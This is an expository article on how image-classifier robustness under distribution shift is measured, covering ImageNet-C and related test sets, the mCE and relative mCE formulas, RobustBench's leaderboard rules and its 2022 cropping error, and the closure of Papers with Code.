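# Leaderboards and testbeds for measuring image classifiers under distribution shift

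## What a robustness score depends on

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns the name of the object in it, chosen from a fixed list. Its accuracy usually falls when the test photographs differ systematically from the training photographs, for instance because they are blurred or show objects from unusual angles. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and they call a classifier robust if its accuracy holds up under one. From 2019 they published many sets of test images for measuring robustness, and then leaderboards, software and tables of results for comparing classifiers.

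Most of this work builds on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from Flickr and other websites. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in it, sorted under 21,841 concepts. The yearly competition they ran from 2010 used a subset, which has not changed since 2012 and is what "ImageNet" usually means. It has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has one correct label. The organisers withheld the test labels, and entrants sent their predictions to a server for scoring.

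Outside the competition, then, researchers use the 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class, as a test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) notes that most papers both developed and tested their models on these images, and it uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for ImageNet. The practice continues in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), which tests on the validation images and sets aside 50,000 training images for validation.

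Modern classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that training adjusts. A pretrained classifier is one whose weights somebody has already trained and published, so others can run it as it is. The network computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which this prediction matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test such systems, the ImageNet competition made both measures popular. A model's standard accuracy is its top-1 accuracy on the ordinary validation images, or on those from a stated subset of the classes. Its shifted accuracy is its accuracy on a test set with a distribution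 shift.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides the shifts into synthetic ones, made by altering existing images (for example, by adding noise or blur), and natural ones, which come from collecting different images and leaving them unaltered. Anyone can apply a synthetic shift to any image and control its strength exactly, but a natural shift can't be applied this way because lighting, setting and type of object may all vary at once.

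Six test sets recur in this field, and only ImageNet-C is synthetic.

- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, consists of the validation images with 15 kinds of damage, or corruptions, each at five strengths, or severities.
- ImageNetV2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected by repeating ImageNet's own procedure as closely as they could; models still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it.
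- ImageNet-A, by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, holds 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 classes, kept because ResNet-50, a widely used network, got them wrong.
- ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, holds 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, holds 50,000 black-and-white sketches from Google image searches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, with some flipped or rotated copies where a search found too few.
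- ObjectNet, by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, holds 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with background, rotation and viewpoint set at random; 113 of its 313 classes are also in ImageNet.

### From image file to score

A published robustness score depends on five choices: which stored image to use, how to preprocess it, which classes the model may choose from, how to average the results, and which models and training data to allow. For example, a test might call for adding heavy Gaussian noise, a random speckle over the whole image, to a validation photograph of a strawberry.

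A classifier's score on noisy images can depend on whether the tester adds the noise in memory or downloads the ImageNet-C files, which Hendrycks and Dietterich saved as lightly compressed JPEGs after adding the noise. A person can hardly tell the two versions apart. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used both to test an Inception-v3 network that they had trained on noisy images. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the downloaded files, a drop they attributed to compression artifacts. The choice also affects how much training on noise appears to help. Averaged over the five severities, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the files.

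Test sets with the same name do not always contain the same images. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities to 50,000 photographs, which makes 3.75 million images, but *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) gives its size as 750,000, a fifth of that. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses random samples of 100,000 images at each severity, drawn from 19 corruptions instead of 15. ImageNetV2 also exists in more than one encoding, and Taori and colleagues report results by default on a copy with JPEG settings similar to ImageNet's.

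Preprocessing turns the file into the grid of numbers that the network takes as input. Software decodes the JPEG, resizes the picture, usually crops it to the centre, and rescales the pixel values. *SysNoise* (2023) shows that three common software libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, produce different pixel values from the same file, partly because some of them use a faster version of the arithmetic. Accuracy drops when the tester decodes with a different library from the one used in training. In tests of heavily cited models for *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the centre crop changed top-1 accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 percentage points.

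Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around every ObjectNet image so that anyone who finds the image in a training set can recognise its source. Testers must remove the border before running a model. Taori and colleagues, who worked with an early copy of the dataset, cut two pixels from each side of the images.

All 1,000 classes are possible answers for the noisy strawberry. A painted strawberry from ImageNet-R would give the tester a further choice, because that set covers only 200 of the classes. The network still computes 1,000 scores, and the tester can either take the highest of them all or ignore the 800 for absent classes and take the highest of the rest. Ignoring them never makes a right answer wrong and sometimes makes a wrong answer right, so the resulting accuracy is at least as high as it would be with all 1,000 classes.

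The ordinary photographs used for comparison need to be limited to the same 200 classes. These are easier to classify than the full 1,000, partly because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted mistakes on ImageNet-R to be glaring and avoided distinctions as fine as that between a Norwich and a Norfolk terrier. They measured a ResNet-50 error of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and 63.9% on ImageNet-R, an increase of 56 points. The usual ResNet-50 error on all 1,000 classes is 23.9%, so using it as the baseline would make the increase appear to be only 40 points.

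A network classifies each image correctly or incorrectly, and the published score is an average over many images. ImageNet-C yields 75 error rates, one for each corruption at each severity. Taori and colleagues take a plain average over the severities of each corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich first divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, because some corruptions are harder than others. They call the resulting score the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is therefore relative to AlexNet's errors, not the percentage of images it misclassifies. The corruptions included in the average can also vary. Ford and colleagues excluded Gaussian noise, on which one of their networks had trained, from their overall figure, and software problems kept them from running motion blur, snow and frost in memory.

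Finally, a robustness score depends on which models are tested and what they were trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich let researchers add other training data but discourage training on the test corruptions, and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. Barbu and colleagues forbid any use of ObjectNet images to adjust a model's weights. Such rules still let models differ in their other training data. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect photographs and no drawings, whereas Instagram is full of drawings, so a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures is better prepared for ImageNet-R than one trained on ImageNet alone. Hendrycks and colleagues found that such training can help on ImageNet-R, but because of this difference they did not count the result as evidence for larger training sets in general. ImageNet-A instead puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because its images were selected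 using ResNet-50's failures. ResNet-50's low score there is partly a result of that selection.

### Why scores from two papers may not compare

The same model can get different scores on ImageNet-C depending on how the test is run. Ford and colleagues measured the average accuracy of an ordinary Inception-v3 as 45.0% when the images were corrupted in memory and 38.8% on the downloaded files, although the in-memory run left out some corruptions, which may account for part of the gap. If two papers reported scores this far apart for different models, a reader couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the models differed or only the procedures.

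Recht and colleagues calculate that, with 10,000 test images, random sampling moves measured accuracy by no more than about one point either way, at 95% confidence. The five choices can move it much further, often by as much as the improvements researchers hope to detect. In the ImageNet-R experiments, training with one simple kind of noise lowered ResNet-50's error by 1.8 points, and the best combination of methods lowered it by 10.7. Forgetting the centre crop can lower accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.5 points, which is enough to hide many such gains or be mistaken for them.

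Evaluation choices affect some models more than others, so a fixed correction cannot make scores from different procedures comparable. On images with Gaussian noise, JPEG compression lowered the score of the network trained on noise by 27 points and that of the ordinary network by fewer than 4. The reliable way to compare two models is to test both with the same procedure.

The ImageNet competition was designed so that one server scored every entry against the same hidden labels by the same rule. The later test sets had no central server. Their makers put the images and labels online, and each research group wrote its own scoring code.

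### Test sets, leaderboards, testbeds and model zoos

Shared tools filled part of that gap, and they come in several forms that are easy to confuse. A test set is a collection of labelled images, perhaps with instructions. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by a stated score. A testbed is code that runs many models on many test sets in the same way, together with stored results. Taori and colleagues built one that covers 204 models under 213 test conditions. A model zoo is a library of trained models that users can load by name.

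One project can be more than one of these. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a leaderboard evaluating more than 120 models, mainly on images altered on purpose to fool a classifier, but also on common corruptions. It also offers a model zoo with more than 80 models, so readers may not be able to load and retest every ranked model. The timm library is mainly a model zoo, but Hugging Face's *timm documentation* also links to tables of results on ImageNet and on shifted test sets for every model with pretrained weights.

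The form of a tool limits what it can standardise. A test set can fix the stored images and, if people follow its instructions, some of the other choices. A leaderboard can also fix the averaging and the rules of entry, and a testbed can run every model with the same code. For each tool, the important questions are which of the five choices it actually fixed and how that affected the scores.

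## ImageNet-C's image files, error formula and results table

Before ImageNet-C, researchers who tested networks on damaged images mostly chose their own kinds of damage. One group used Gaussian noise and blur, another used impulse noise, and a third used noise and elastic distortion. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common test that would keep researchers from changing the criteria or reporting only favourable results. They published the images with training rules and a scoring formula, and they keep a table of results in the project's code repository.

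### The corruptions and the training rule

The 15 corruptions fall into four groups. The last column below gives the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012, averaged over the five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich use these 15 error rates in their score.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | poor light | 88.6 |
| Noise | Shot noise | the graininess of light itself | 89.4 |
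| Noise | Impulse noise | bit errors that change single pixels | 92.3 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a camera out of focus | 82.0 |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | a view through frosted glass | 82.6 |
| Blur | Motion blur | a moving camera | 78.6 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | a camera rushing towards the object | 79.8 |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | 86.7 |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on the lens | 82.7 |
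| Weather | Fog | fog | 81.9 |
| Weather | Brightness | changing daylight | 56.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | lighting that raises or lowers contrast | 85.3 |
| Digital | Elastic | stretching or squeezing of small regions | 64.6 |
| Digital | Pixelation | enlargement of a low-resolution image | 71.8 |
| Digital | JPEG | lossy compression | 60.7 |

The score averages directly over the 15 corruptions, so grouping them does not affect it. But the average for a single group depends on which corruptions it includes, and later authors group them differently. For example, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) counts brightness as digital damage rather than weather.

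Damage can be barely visible at severity 1 and can nearly destroy the picture at severity 5. Real damage also varies at the same strength, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, such as by giving every foggy image its own cloud.

ImageNet-C also has four extra corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker. Developers can use these four to choose between versions of a model. If they chose using the 15 test corruptions, they would gradually fit the model to the test and overestimate its robustness. The official score leaves out the extra four, so an average over all 19 corruptions is a different measure.

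The rule against training on the test corruptions has the same purpose, which is to measure how a network handles corruptions it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich do allow training on images altered in other ways, such as by uniform noise, cropping or mirroring. People easily handle unfamiliar changes to an image, such as a new Instagram filter, but networks often do not. Earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to prepare a network for others.

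### From 75 error rates to one score

Hendrycks and Dietterich combine a model's error rates at the five severities of a corruption and divide by AlexNet's result:

corruption error = (model's average error on the corruption) ÷ (AlexNet's average error on the corruption)

mCE = average of the 15 corruption errors

The ImageNet-C paper uses sums over the severities instead of averages, which gives the same ratio because both sums have five terms. Papers usually report the result as a percentage, often without the percent sign. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Scores can exceed 100; SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4.

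A model can reach a low mCE either because it is accurate in general or because damage costs it little. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a second score that first subtracts the clean error, meaning the error on the ordinary validation images:

relative corruption error = (model's average error on the corruption − its clean error) ÷ (AlexNet's average error on the corruption − AlexNet's clean error)

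relative mCE = average of the 15 relative corruption errors

Their printed formula has no brackets around the subtraction, so a programmer could add up the errors at all five severities and then subtract the clean error only once. The clean error must be subtracted at every severity, as Wang and colleagues write it, because only that reading reproduces the published scores.

The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose the test had only two corruptions, Gaussian noise and brightness. In this example, AlexNet's errors are real, and those of models A and B are invented.

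| | Clean error (%) | Error under noise (%) | Error under brightness (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 88.6 | 56.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 35 | 64.8 | 102.0 |
| Model B | 30 | 62 | 38 | 68.6 | 66.2 |

Model A's corruption errors are 60 ÷ 88.6 = 67.7% and 35 ÷ 56.5 = 61.9%, which average to 64.8. Model B's are 70.0% and 67.3%, so A has the better mCE. The relative score divides each model's increase over its clean error by AlexNet's increase. AlexNet's error rises by 45.1 points under noise and 13.0 under brightness. A's rises by 40 and 15 points, which gives 88.7% and 115.4%, or 102.0 on average. B's rises by 32 and 8 points, which gives 71.0% and 61.5%, or 66.2 on average.

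B therefore has a much better relative mCE, although it makes more mistakes than A on clean images, under noise and under brightness changes. A is the better choice for someone who needs a classifier to use. The relative score helps researchers measure how much corruption adds to a model's error, but a model can get a better relative score by doing worse on clean images.

In a milder case from the published results, ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7 against 84.7) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0 against 103.9). From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by 23.3 points while relative mCE rose by 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better architectures had made networks more accurate in general but had hardly changed their robustness to corruptions as such. Other designs did better than ResNet-50 on both scores. DenseNet-121, for example, has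 an mCE of 73.4 and a relative mCE of 92.8, although it makes more mistakes on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%).

### What dividing by AlexNet's error does

The division adjusts for the corruptions' unequal difficulty by giving more weight to those that AlexNet handled well. An extra percentage point of error raises mCE by 0.12 points on brightness and by 0.07 on impulse noise. The weights in relative mCE are even more uneven. Brightness lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 13 points and impulse noise by nearly 49, so a point lost on brightness counts almost four times as much as one lost on impulse noise. On JPEG compression, which lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 17 points, SqueezeNet's relative corruption error is 229%.

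Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline could replace AlexNet in the formula, even an imaginary one that gets every image wrong, which would make mCE the plain average error. AlexNet was a familiar point of comparison in 2019, but few people now have a sense of how well it performs, so the score means little until it is converted to an error rate. Based on the published corruption errors, ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 corresponds to mistakes on about 61% of the corrupted images, and AlexNet's 100 to about 79%. The weights are also out of date, since they depend on how many errors a 2012 network made on each type of corruption.

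Later papers have kept AlexNet as the baseline because scores computed with a new one would not be comparable with earlier scores. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* covers work up to 2024 and still uses it. The divisors are now copied as constants, and *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists them to six decimal places.

These constants are valid only for the images they were measured on, so a tester who generates new corrupted images should run AlexNet on those too. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) warns that researchers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure, and it names the earlier work that supplied both its images and its AlexNet errors. Alongside mCE, it reports the plain average error, which readers can interpret directly without a baseline.

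### The repository's results table

Researchers could either download the 2019 paper's corrupted images or re-create them. In the repository, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend using the saved JPEG files instead of computing the corruptions in memory, so that the evaluation is deterministic and consistent. Noise and fog vary each time they are generated, so downloading the files ensures that everyone tests on the same pixels. The files also include the extra compression that greatly reduced the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network.

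The results table started small. An early copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's repository lists only an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained partly on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs repainted in the style of other pictures. The heading specified the ResNet-50 architecture and nothing else. Hendrycks and Dietterich later restricted the table to models trained on ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class set, and tested on images of 224 by 224 pixels. They also added a column headed "Standalone?", which separates single methods from combinations of several. Both kinds of work are valuable, they explain, but not necessarily comparable. These are eight of the ten rows:

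| Method | Standalone? | mCE (%) | Clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment+AugMix | No | 53.6 | 24.2 |
| Assemble-ResNet50 | No | 56.5 | 17.9 |
| AugMix | Yes | 65.3 | 22.47 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Yes | 69.3 | 25.41 |
| Group-wise Inhibition+DataAug | No | 69.6 | 22.4 |
| Patch Uniform | Yes | 74.3 | 24.5 |
| Group-wise Inhibition | Yes | 75.3 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | n/a | 76.7 | 23.85 |

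AugMix, for example, trains the network on images altered by random mixtures of simple operations and pushes it toward consistent predictions for different versions of the same image. Adding DeepAugment, another way of altering the training images, lowers the mCE by a further 11.7 points.

Limiting the table to one architecture matters because ResNeXt-101, a larger network, reaches an mCE of 62.2 without any special robustness method and would rank third here. The table does not include relative mCE, but the clean errors help in interpreting each mCE. Assemble-ResNet50's clean error is almost six points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's, so part of its low mCE comes from better accuracy in general. DeepAugment+AugMix has a slightly higher clean error than the ordinary network, which makes its low mCE stronger evidence of robustness to corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise readers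 to check each paper's results on all 15 corruptions, because some methods help on noise and little else.

The table gains a row only when researchers beat the record and submit their result. In March 2025, an index listed the repository's last change as August 2022. The table was already incomplete by then. A survey by Wang and colleagues lists a ResNet-50 trained with a method called RoHL at an error score of 47.9, well below the best score in the repository.

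### Reported scores and rerun models

The repository's table collects scores that authors report, so the baselines behind them can differ. According to one of the table's notes, Patch Uniform started from a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6, rather than the 76.7 listed in the table. The method therefore lowered the score by 6.3 points, although a reader of the table would calculate 2.4.

Other papers also use different baselines. *Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022) reports an mCE of 80.1 for its own ordinary ResNet-50 and 76.5 for the improved version. That is a gain of 3.6 points, but the improved version is only 0.2 points better than the repository's baseline. Wang and colleagues tested another set of ResNet-50 weights, also trained on ImageNet alone, which had a standard accuracy of 80.09% instead of the usual 76% and an mCE of 67.98. Baselines that share the name ResNet-50 therefore differ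 by more than 12 points, which is more than the 11.4 points between AugMix and the repository's baseline. To identify a baseline, a reader needs to know the training recipe or, better, the exact weights, as well as the architecture and training set.

The maintainers of a table can instead run the models themselves. Wang and colleagues first collected published results for 25 methods on ResNet-50 and found that seven had no mCE, only other measures of error. They then wrote a common evaluation program and ran pretrained networks through it on ImageNet-C and three related test sets, so the same code scored every network on the same images.

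This kind of table takes more computation to produce, since ImageNet-C alone requires 3.75 million predictions from each model. It can also include only models with available weights, and Wang and colleagues' reruns cover general-purpose networks instead of the 25 robustness methods they had collected. A rerun still requires choosing which weights to use. DenseNet-161 scored 66.4 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper and 69.12 in the newer tests.

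### Papers with Code and its closure

The largest collection of reported scores was the website Papers with Code. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, according to the education company Coursera, and Facebook acquired it in December 2019. By then it linked more than 18,000 papers to their code and had 1,500 leaderboards. Anyone could submit results, and the site also had software that extracted tables of results from papers (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026, *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*).

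The website OpenCodePapers has a similar table, *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, but unlike the repository's table, it mixes architectures, training data and image sizes. Its mCE scores run from 28.2 for DINOv2, a model with 1.1 billion weights, to 76.7 for the ResNet-50 of 2019. Scores vary widely even within one architecture. CAFormer-B36 scores 42.6 in its basic form, 31.8 with training on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and 30.8 with that training and 384-pixel images. The extra data alone accounts for almost 11 points, about the same improvement as AugMix.

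Some labels need checking against the original papers. OpenCodePapers gives "Group-wise Inhibition" an mCE of 69.6, but the repository lists that figure for the method combined with data augmentation and 75.3 for the method alone. Six entries have only a plain accuracy, so they cannot be ranked by mCE. According to a note beside ConvNeXt-XL, its training augmentations overlap with ImageNet-C, so the model's 38.8 may partly reflect training on the kinds of corruption in the test.

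Collections of reported scores are still useful because they can expose weak baselines. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) gathered 27,723 results from 885 papers in another field, which studies data arranged as networks. In 67.1% of the papers he analysed, at least one method had a score significantly worse than another paper had already recorded for it. The share was lower for a group of datasets with a manually maintained leaderboard. Ritzert acknowledges that his tables may merge results from incompatible test procedures, which are hard even for a human reader to tell apart.

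Papers with Code closed on 24 July 2025. The next day, Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond announced a partnership with Meta to replace the site. The old address now leads to Hugging Face's list of trending papers. López-Moreno and colleagues list historical result tables and links to independent code among the losses, and they consider the information not fully recoverable. Much of the raw material survives in a public archive linked by Coursera, including the evaluation tables. The archive was last updated in September 2025 and is static, so it has no results from later papers.

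Papers with Code accepted results from any source, but Hugging Face's leaderboards require a model to be publicly available on its platform and to work with a supported evaluation program. This makes results easier to check but excludes those that exist only in a paper. Others are trying to rebuild the broader record. *Reviving Papers with Code* (2026), by nielz_r of Hugging Face's open-source team, describes a new version in which AI agents read papers and generate the leaderboards, while a person still verifies the results.

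## RobustBench's common-corruption leaderboard

RobustBench avoids the main weakness of reported scores because its maintainers run the models themselves with one program. They keep corruption leaderboards for ImageNet-C and for two smaller tests built the same way, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which use tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. But the project began with adversarial attacks, and some of its rules make sense only for them.

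### From attacks to corruptions

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would not. By 2021 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on the topic, and Croce and colleagues found it often unclear which proposed defences worked. If an attack fails, the defence may be good or the attack may be weak. One defence's developers had reported an accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduced it to 18.5%, and repeating one of the four from 30 random starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

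RobustBench started from a leaderboard of AutoAttack results, and Croce and colleagues opened its code repository in June 2020. They added corruptions because these, like adversarial perturbations, should not change a classifier's answer. In 2021, corruptions accounted for only 26 of the 127 entries across the project's leaderboards (15 for CIFAR-10, 4 for CIFAR-100 and 7 for ImageNet).

Accuracy under attack is a worst-case measure, in which an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change, whereas the corruption score is an average. If a network recognises a strawberry in 60 of its 75 corrupted versions, those 60 count towards its corruption score, but an attacker would need only one of the 15 failures to make the image count as wrong.

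### How a model gets onto the leaderboard

The RobustBench README, by Croce and colleagues, explains how a research group can enter a new ImageNet model. The group first runs the project's evaluation program on the model, selecting the corruption test and specifying how to resize and crop the images. The program writes a file with the model's standard accuracy and its accuracy on corrupted images. The group adds the paper's title, authors and venue, the model's architecture, and whether training used additional data. It then fills in a form on the project's GitHub page.

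The maintainers accept a model only if a public paper describes the method, the authors share the trained weights, and the model meets three technical rules, which the next part explains. Authors who don't want to publish their weights can email them to the maintainers, who then rank the model but leave it out of the model zoo. Croce and colleagues also allow temporary entries without weights if the authors run AutoAttack themselves, but they mark these as unverified and may remove them later.

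For a public model, the contributor supplies code that builds the network and downloads its weights. Anyone can then load the model with two lines of code by giving its name, the dataset and the type of test. The zoo's code includes the model's own pixel scaling, which outside testers could easily get wrong. Croce and colleagues say that even when authors publish their weights, small differences in architecture and scaling make it slow work to run many models in one framework.

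The maintainers then repeat the evaluation independently. They also flag any model that used extra training data, since this gives a clear advantage. The 2021 results for CIFAR-10-C include two pairs of networks from one research group, and the networks in each pair share an architecture. With extra data, the score rises from 84.9% to 87.7% in the first pair and from 76.4% to 81.8% in the second.

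The flag is either yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a modest addition from a billion web images. The README tables omit it. The entry requirements do not include Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions. One CIFAR-10 entry has the identifier "Kireev2021Effectiveness_Gauss50percent", which suggests the model was trained with Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruptions.

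The maintainers publish each model's standard accuracy and its average accuracy on corrupted images. For CIFAR-10, they also provide a file with the result for each corruption at each severity. Readers can use this file to recalculate the average in another way or to look up the corruption that matters for their application.

### Three rules made for attacks

All three technical rules exist because of attacks, although Croce and colleagues require them of every new entry.

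A model must generally have non-zero gradients. The gradient measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's scores, and most of AutoAttack's methods follow it. If a network first rounds its pixel values coarsely, a small change usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and gives these methods no direction to follow, even though images that fool the network may still exist.

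A model must also be deterministic. Randomness makes the gradient noisy, which weakens standard attacks. It may also make the model classify the same image differently on different runs, so accuracy under attack would need a new definition.

The last rule forbids optimisation loops, in which the model runs a repeated search for each image before making a prediction. One such defence searches for a clean image that resembles the input and classifies that instead. Calculating a gradient through the whole search is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so testers have to design a special attack for each defence.

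Corruption tests need none of this, because the corrupted images already exist and the tester only has to run the model and count the correct answers. A model with random steps would score slightly differently each time, but over hundreds of thousands of predictions the variation would be less than a tenth of a point. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could discourage some lines of research, but they preferred a reliable evaluation to one open to every defence. They promise to relax the rules if somebody finds a standard way to test the excluded methods.

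For corruptions, the ban on optimisation loops has the largest effect, because it excludes many methods that adjust a network during testing, using the corrupted images but not their labels. Croce and colleagues say such defences break the rule, and they mention a standard evaluation for them as possible future work.

A ResNet-50 normally rescales its internal signals using averages from its training images. Adapting it by replacing those with averages from the corrupted images lowers its mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, a bigger improvement than AugMix achieves. This form of adaptation involves no search, so the wording of the rule does not clearly exclude it. There is still good reason to rank adapted models separately, because they have used information about the test images that the other models did not have, and their prediction for one image can depend on which other images the tester supplies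 with it.

### The score and the number of test images

RobustBench's score is the plain average of a model's accuracy over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity:

corruption score = (sum of the 75 accuracies) ÷ 75

RobustBench's score is the percentage of corrupted images that the model classifies correctly, so higher is better, unlike with mCE. Every corruption has the same weight because RobustBench doesn't divide by AlexNet's errors, so a gain of 15 points on any one of them raises the score by 1 point. Two models can therefore tie on RobustBench and have different mCEs.

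The ImageNet leaderboards use a fixed random sample of 5,000 of the 50,000 validation images. Croce and colleagues drew the sample and published the list because attacking every image would take too long. AutoAttack needed 11.8 hours for one CIFAR-10 model. They use the same sample for corruptions, although these tests take much less computation than attacks. Each model makes 5,000 × 75 = 375,000 predictions, a tenth of the full ImageNet-C. For CIFAR-10, the README's example submission uses all 10,000 test images.

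A score near 50% on 5,000 images has a sampling error of about 1.4 points either way, at 95% confidence. Testing 75 versions of each image may reduce this only a little, because a photograph that is hard to recognise in fog is often hard to recognise in snow. Comparisons between models are more precise than individual scores because all models are tested on the same photographs. Even so, a gap of a few tenths of a point between two models could disappear or reverse on the full set.

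The program lets each model's developers choose the preprocessing. Croce and colleagues treat image size and cropping as design choices, like the architecture. They also found that using different versions of PyTorch and torchvision, the software that runs the networks and prepares the images, changed standard accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight images out of 5,000. They suspected that small differences in how the versions resize images were the cause, and in 2021 they required one exact version of each library.

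### The cropping error of 2022

In May 2022 Croce and colleagues announced that they had been preparing the ImageNet-C images incorrectly. Ordinary ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so testers commonly resize them to 256 pixels and crop them to the central 224 by 224. Hendrycks and Dietterich had already cropped the images to that size when they made ImageNet-C, but RobustBench's program enlarged them to 256 by 256 and cropped them again.

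The second crop removed a strip equivalent to 14 pixels of the original file from every side, or about 23% of the picture's area. The networks received the rest of each corrupted photograph 14% larger than it should have been, and the enlargement had slightly altered the image by recalculating every pixel.

An older copy of the README by Croce and colleagues preserves the scores from before the correction. The table compares them with the scores RobustBench published soon afterwards. All the models are ResNet-50s except the last, which is a wider version of that network.

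| Model | Before the fix (%) | After the fix (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Many Faces of Robustness* | 51.61 | 52.65 | +1.04 |
| AugMix | 46.91 | 48.31 | +1.40 |
| Trained on Stylized ImageNet and ordinary photographs | 44.48 | 45.52 | +1.04 |
| Ordinary training | 38.12 | 39.23 | +1.11 |
| Trained on Stylized ImageNet only | 37.95 | 39.53 | +1.58 |
| Trained against attacks | 34.60 | 35.69 | +1.09 |

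The correction raised every score, but by different amounts, so the order changed. Croce and colleagues report that the top two entries swapped places. The network from *The Many Faces of Robustness* moved into first with 52.65%, and NoisyMix, a training method that mixes altered images and adds noise, fell to second with 52.25%. Lower down, the network trained only on Stylized ImageNet overtook the ordinary one.

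Because every model ran through the same code, the maintainers could correct the mistake in one place and rerun all the models.

The same entries gained a further 0.2 to 1.0 points between the table published soon after the fix and the one in the current README. AugMix gained the most, and its standard accuracy also rose, from 76.98% to 77.34%. Standard accuracy is measured on ordinary photographs, which the cropping error did not affect, so something else must have caused that change. Croce and colleagues warn that results can vary slightly with software package versions, and the project now requires only minimum versions of PyTorch and torchvision. But the 0.36-point change in standard accuracy is more than twice the largest difference they measured in 2021, so software versions may not be the whole explanation.

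### ImageNet-3DCC as a second test

Also in May 2022, the maintainers added ImageNet-3DCC (3D Common Corruptions). By then researchers had been using ImageNet-C for three years, and Croce and colleagues noted that existing models might have overfitted to it. That is, researchers may have chosen, perhaps unintentionally, methods that work better on its 15 corruptions than on image damage in general. Testing models on a new set of corruptions can show how much of the improvement carries over to other kinds of damage.

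ImageNet-3DCC accounts for how far each part of a scene is from the camera. ImageNet-C applies the same motion blur to the whole picture, but when a real camera moves, nearby objects blur more than distant ones. *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition*, the paper that introduced the test, argues that corruptions based on a scene's geometry are more likely to occur in the real world, and reports that the test exposes weaknesses that ImageNet-C misses.

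There are 12 corruptions, again at five severities:

- focus on nearby or on distant objects (two corruptions)
- motion blur from a camera moving sideways or forwards (two)
- fog, flash and low light (three)
- sensor noise, bit errors and a reduced number of colours (three)
- two forms of H.265 video compression (two)

Some of these don't depend on distance, and a few resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C. The README's example uses 5,000 images for each combination, for a total of 300,000 predictions.

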